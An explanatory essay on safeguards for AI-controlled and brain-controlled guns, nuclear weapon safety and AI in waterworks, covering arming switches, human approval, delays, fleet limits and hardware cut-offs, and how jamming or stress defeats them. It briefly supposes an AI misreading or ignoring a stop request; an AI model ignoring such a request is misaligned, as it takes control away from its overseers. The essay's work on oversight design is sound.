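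Some safeguards block far fewer genuine commands than others, though. In the eight-hour watch, the stricter decoder threshold lost nearly half of the genuine commands that the original threshold detected. A separate switch that sticks open once in 1,000 uses would lose only one in 1,000. Designers should therefore try to achieve "never" by adding parts that fail for different reasons, rather than by making one part extremely cautious.

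### What nuclear engineers learned from accidents

Crews of early American nuclear bombers kept the nuclear material separate from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers began to seal the material inside the weapon, and safety then depended on switches.

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of them. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, wrote in a later memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. He added that other bombs had flown with this switch in the armed position because of short circuits or human error.

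Suppose each of the four mechanisms fails in one accident out of 100. If they failed independently, all four would fail together in one accident out of 100 million. But at Goldsboro, one event defeated three of them, so the real protection was much closer to that of a single switch.

In the late 1960s, Sandia set up a safety department that tested components in fires and other accident conditions. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and impacts forced switches closed. The engineers concluded that they could not foresee every accident, so they looked for designs that would stay safe even if no one knew exactly what had happened. They based these designs on four principles that also apply to the example vehicle.

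| Principle | In a nuclear weapon | In the example vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Barriers keep stray energy away from the parts that cause the explosion | Neither the decoder nor the AI has a direct connection to the firing mechanism |
| Incompatibility | Only a complex signal, which accidents are very unlikely to imitate, can pass the barrier | Arming requires a deliberate physical act that a fault or stray thought can't imitate |
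| Inoperability | In a fire, a part that the weapon needs fails before the barriers do | Damage disables the gun before it disables the safeguards |
| Independence | Several sets of safeguards fail for different reasons | The safeguards have their own power, sensors and software |

The arming signal is the most useful idea for a control link. The weapon doesn't contain the signal until its crew deliberately arms it, so no fault inside the weapon can produce it. If the arming switch receives a wrong signal, it locks permanently in the safe position.

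An AI that has never had the arming code can't send it, whatever its objective. An imagined button press or keyword is a poor arming signal because it comes through the same electrodes as the command. Locking the vehicle permanently after one wrong code is probably too strict, since a typing error would send it back to the depot. The vehicle could allow three attempts, but a thief would also have three chances to guess the code.

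### The targets of 1968

An early Defense Department study set the acceptable risk by assuming that the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. It proposed a maximum of one accidental explosion in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 years for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, agencies were calculating these risks in different ways, and it was often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime.

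In 1968 Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set two limits that are still essentially in force. In normal storage and operation, the probability of a premature nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over each weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. For 10,000 weapons, the first limit allows a total risk of about one in 100,000 over their lifetimes. For 30 accidents, the second allows a total risk of about three in 100,000.

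Both limits apply only to component malfunctions that occur before the weapon receives the signal that prepares it for firing. They don't cover a president who believes a false alarm or a crew that launches without authority. A weapon could meet both limits and still destroy a city because of a mistaken order, so meeting them doesn't show that the rest of the control link is safe.

Engineers reach such figures by combining safeguards that they can test separately, such as the decoder and interlock. According to Weaver, if two independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases, both will fail together once in a million, and three will fail together once in a billion. He adds that independence becomes harder to achieve as the design grows more complex.

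### Arming the example vehicle

In the brain-controlled vehicle, the decoder issues about 29 unintended commands to fire per eight-hour watch. Suppose the designer keeps the gun disconnected except while the soldier has it armed, a total of 10 minutes per watch. If the errors are spread evenly, only 10/480 of them, or about 0.6 per watch, occur while the gun is armed.

The designer then adds a switch that the soldier has to hold closed while giving the command. If the soldier is holding it closed by mistake during one in 1,000 unintended commands, 0.0006 unintended commands per watch get past the switch, or about one every 1,700 watches.

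But the errors may have a common cause. A soldier who comes under fire may clench both jaw and hand, so that muscle signals disturb the decoder just as the fingers close the switch. If the switch is closed during 5% of the unintended commands, the figure rises to 0.03. Stress can also make the decoder less accurate. The last row of the table is for a decoder whose false-alarm rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.48%, as in the earlier example of signal drift.

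| Safeguards | Unintended shots per watch | On average, one every |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder alone | 28.8 | 17 minutes |
| Gun armed for only 10 minutes | 0.6 | 1.7 watches |
| Separate switch added, closed by mistake once in 1,000 | 0.0006 | 1,700 watches |
| Stress makes the errors coincide 5% of the time | 0.03 | 33 watches |
| Stress also worsens the decoder | 0.14 | 7 watches |

The difference between 1,700 watches and 33 comes entirely from one assumption about independence, so testers have to check that assumption by measurement. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. For the vehicle, testers could unload the gun, put soldiers through stressful exercises, and record how often the switch is closed when the decoder makes an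 error. If the switch were closed in three out of 60 errors, the true share could still be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. To show that the share is below one in 1,000, they would need to record about 3,000 errors, with the switch closed in none of them.

Someone also has to decide how many unintended shots are acceptable. Saltini and Pan recommend borrowing a method from nuclear power regulation, in which the regulator sets the required result and the designer chooses how to achieve it. Their example is a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether a cord or an automatic device opens it.

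Suppose an army with 100 vehicles, each on one watch a day, accepts one unintended shot in ten years, or one in 365,000 watches. The design with independent errors would fire by mistake about 220 times as often, and the one with 5% coincidence about 11,000 times as often. Either the army has to accept many more unintended shots or the designer has to add more safeguards.

Requiring the soldier to arm the gun first also reduces the number of genuine shots. If one of the five times the soldier wants to fire passes before the soldier can arm the gun, the decoder carries out about 3.8 commands instead of 4.75. Soldiers who find this frustrating may leave the gun armed for the whole watch. With 5% coincidence, that would cause about 1.4 unintended shots per watch, so the arming should expire automatically.

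The switch is the most effective safeguard, but it also makes a brain-controlled gun harder to sell, because it removes most of the reason for firing by brain signal. A soldier with a free hand to hold the switch could use that hand to pull an ordinary trigger. A foot pedal would free the hand, but then the foot could fire the gun too.

### A second approval of a different kind

Like two-person control, a second approval works best if the two checks are independent. For the AI vehicle, a person watching through a separate camera could approve each target. A simple sensor could also block the gun whenever it detects a radio beacon worn by friendly soldiers. The sensor can't recognise civilians, but it can prevent friendly fire without having to interpret the scene. A missing beacon must never count as evidence that someone is an enemy, as the silent transponder on the British Tornado showed.

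The main drawback of requiring approval is that it takes time and staff. If the approver is available 90% of the time and wrongly refuses 5% of valid targets, the gun can engage only about 86% of valid targets. The safeguard also fails if the approver is too rushed to check the target.

The approver should also have to do something, such as turning a key, so that silence never counts as approval. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 applies a similar principle to nuclear weapons, stating as policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. That rules out a system that launches unless someone objects, but one person turning a key on an AI's advice might satisfy it.

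### A delay that matches the harm

A delay is more valuable when nobody can undo the action. Steering needs almost no delay, because the soldier can correct a wrong turn. Firing a shot needs some delay, and an order to launch nuclear missiles needs the longest. The delay also has to come before the irreversible step. Bob Corker, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, opened a 2017 hearing by saying that nobody can revoke a launch order once the president has given it and the system has verified it.

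The right length for the delay before firing depends on what people can learn during it. Suppose the AI vehicle needs four seconds to move to where it can show a suspect from another side, the supervisor needs four seconds to look, and pressing a stop button takes one. A nine-second delay gives the supervisor time to judge the new view and stop the shot. A delay of three seconds would only postpone the shot, because the vehicle would still be moving when it ended. An enemy could fire several times in nine seconds, but the vehicle carries nobody, so usually only the machine would be damaged. If it is protecting soldiers nearby, the delay could get people killed, and the soldiers may have to defend themselves with their own weapons.

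Corker also said that there is "no time for debate" if an enemy's missiles are on their way. That is true as long as the country plans to launch before they arrive. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) wants the United States to give up this option, known as launch on warning, along with first use of nuclear weapons. He would build a command system that can survive an attack and order retaliation afterwards. Such a system is expensive, and a state with few hidden weapons may not trust it, but it lets a country delay its decision without losing the ability to retaliate.

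Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) said that nobody has properly compared AI with other ways of giving leaders more time to decide, such as a change of doctrine. Supporters of AI say it would provide that time. The report recommends making the comparison before anyone adds AI, and keeping AI out of launch authority altogether.

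### Limits on number, area and time

Limits can stop one mistake from turning into many, though they don't prevent the first. Suppose each AI vehicle may engage three targets before a person has to renew its permission. If 100 vehicles all misread wedding parties as attackers, they could still engage 300 targets. A limit on the whole fleet works better. For example, two engagements of the same kind within a minute could make the rest of the fleet hold fire until a person has looked at both. This requires the vehicles to communicate, and an enemy could use two decoys to trigger this pause just before a real attack.

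A limit on area should apply to where the bullets can land, as well as where the vehicle may drive. Machine-gun bullets can travel more than three kilometres, so a vehicle firing from an empty field may still hit a village. Enforcing the limit also requires an accurate position for the vehicle. An enemy can jam satellite navigation, which would disable a gun designed to lock whenever the position is uncertain. An enemy can also imitate the satellite signals, and the gun may then fire in the wrong place. Comparing the satellite position with the distance the wheels have travelled would expose many of the larger errors.

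Permission should also expire, because the situation changes. A street that was empty at two o'clock may be full of people half an hour later. A 10-minute limit forces a commander to look again, but with 20 vehicles in continuous use, it would mean 120 renewals an hour, or one every 30 seconds. The commander would soon renew permission without looking, and so would need fewer armed vehicles or a longer limit in places where little changes.

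A device that the AI can't reprogram should enforce all three limits. If the AI counts its own shots, a fault in the AI can affect both the shooting and the count.

### Cutting the link and losing it

If every other safeguard fails, someone has to be able to stop the gun. The safest cut-off breaks the power supply to the firing mechanism without going through the controller's software. A stop button that only sends a request to the AI is inadequate, because the AI may misread or ignore the request. A cut-off can't recall bullets already fired, and it is of little use if there is no rule for when to use it, as was the case at Knight Capital.

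A radio cut-off command may also not get through if an enemy is jamming the link. The designer can instead make the gun stay live only while it receives a permission signal every second. If the signal stops, the gun disarms itself. This makes the vehicle fail-safe, but ordinary radio faults will also disarm the gun.

Suppose 5% of the signals get lost at random. If the gun disarms after three missed signals in a row, it will do so by chance about once every 2 hours 20 minutes of armed operation. If it disarms after five, this falls to about once every 940 hours, but a gun that has really lost its supervisor stays live for two more seconds. Real losses come in bursts, for example when the vehicle drives behind a building, so false disarming would be more frequent. An enemy with a jammer can also disarm the gun at will. This is a serious drawback, and it will tempt commanders to disable the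 safeguard, as they might with the arming limit.

The designer has to decide what else the vehicle does after losing the link. Standing still is simplest, though an enemy may then capture a loaded gun. Driving home protects the gun but requires the software to avoid people on the way. A drone can't stand still for long and needs a safe place to land. The decision is even harder for a ship's automatic gun under missile attack, because the crew may die if the gun holds fire. But the designer can connect the gun to its own ship by wire, which makes losing the link much less likely.

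### Roger Fisher's proposal

All of these safeguards make it somewhat harder to carry out a decision. In 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, proposed making it much harder for the US president. Galchen (2025), in *Why Don't We Take Nuclear Weapons Seriously?*, describes him as a wartime pilot who later advised both sides in the Iran hostage crisis.

An officer carrying the nuclear launch codes accompanies the president everywhere. Roger Fisher, quoted by Neatorama (2015), feared that the president might approve a nuclear war in jargon, as an abstract question. He suggested putting the code in a capsule and implanting it next to the heart of a volunteer, who would carry a butcher knife. To launch the weapons, the president would have to kill the volunteer by hand and look at "what an innocent death is". According to *Roger Fisher on proxy murder*, his friends in the Pentagon answered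 that this would distort the president's judgement and that "he might never push the button".

Fisher assumed that distance had already distorted the president's judgement, and some evidence supports him. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments in which 2,957 American adults imagined a war with Iran. They chose between continuing a ground war and dropping a nuclear bomb that would kill either 100,000 or two million Iranian civilians. The bomb would save 8,000 American soldiers in each comparison, but support for it was lower when it would reduce expected American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than when it would reduce them from 8,000 to zero. How much participants valued a life depended on how many others were at risk.

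The survey didn't test whether killing one person would correct this. A study by Federica Alfeo and colleagues comes closer to Fisher's idea. According to PsyPost's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*, they tried to separate the effect of being near a victim from that of the kind of action, such as pushing someone or pulling a lever, and found that distance affects people's choices. The dilemmas were imagined, though, and a president facing a real attack may react differently.

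Even if the killing had the effect Fisher wanted, it would be a poor test of a launch order. It would stop only a president who couldn't bear to stab someone, so it would be weakest against the most ruthless leader. It also wouldn't give the president better information, so one who believed a false alarm and thought millions of compatriots were about to die might go through with it.

There are also practical objections. The volunteer could run away, fall ill or die in the enemy's first strike, leaving the country unable to retaliate, and an enemy who knew this might be more willing to attack. Officials would probably keep a copy of the code, which would make the volunteer's role ceremonial. The state would also be asking its president to kill an innocent person who may have agreed years earlier but now want to live.

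The Pentagon's objection is weaker than these. Greater reluctance to start a nuclear war would be good in most situations where a president might consider starting one. The drawback mainly concerns retaliation, as it does with requiring a second official's agreement.

A less violent form of friction could keep part of the benefit. Rules could require officials to state in plain words which cities a strike would hit and how many people it would probably kill, and require the president to repeat this before giving the order. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* also warns that a strike killing thousands may look like a "lesser evil" beside one killing millions. Officials should therefore always offer a non-nuclear option and leave out any option that serves only to make another look moderate. This would cost almost nothing and take no time in a crisis.

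### Power, water and industry

Designers of power grids and waterworks face a different form of the always/never problem. Disarming a gun usually harms nobody, but stopping one of these systems can be as dangerous as letting it run. A stopped water pump, for example, may leave a hospital without water.

The main guidance for these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. *Operational technology* means the computers and devices that control physical processes, such as those in dams, factories and traffic systems. The guidance's four principles are to understand AI, decide whether the plant needs it, set up rules and testing for it, and build in oversight and ways to fail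 safely.

The agencies tell operators to check whether established technology would do the job before choosing AI. They say simpler predictive models can be used close to the machinery, for instance to spot signs of a failing generator. But they say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because these models can invent plausible but false information and because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

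Several recommendations from CISA and its partners resemble the safeguards for the vehicle. Operators should limit how far AI can control equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. They should prefer designs that send plant data to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back into the plant. This form of isolation suits an AI that only gives advice. An AI that changes how equipment runs should have safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, and points at which a person has to intervene.

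They also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control, with thresholds for switching set in advance. Buyers should negotiate contracts that let the operator turn AI features off.

If an AI sets the dose of chlorine at a waterworks, a simple controller outside the AI could keep the dose between a fixed minimum and maximum, and return to a standard dose if the AI fails or the connection drops. The safe state here is to continue treatment, even if less efficiently, because stopping the chlorine would let germs through. The safeguard fails if the AI and the controller rely on the same broken sensor. It also doesn't catch a dose that stays within the limits but is slightly wrong for months.

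Manual control works as a fallback only if enough staff can run the equipment without AI. CISA and its partners warn that staff may lose the skills to do so, and recommend training them to check the AI's output with other sensors or their own senses. Staff numbers matter too. If the same AI fails at 40 pumping stations and four people work separately, each taking an hour per station, restoring them all takes ten hours. If the water tanks last only six hours, some will run dry before then. An operator can check for this problem beforehand by switching the AI off everywhere in an exercise and timing the recovery.

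The guidance is voluntary and leaves operators to set their own thresholds. The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for office and business systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. A regulator could make the advice a requirement without prescribing a particular device. For example, it could require that a city's water stay safe to drink for 48 hours after all the AI systems at the waterworks fail.
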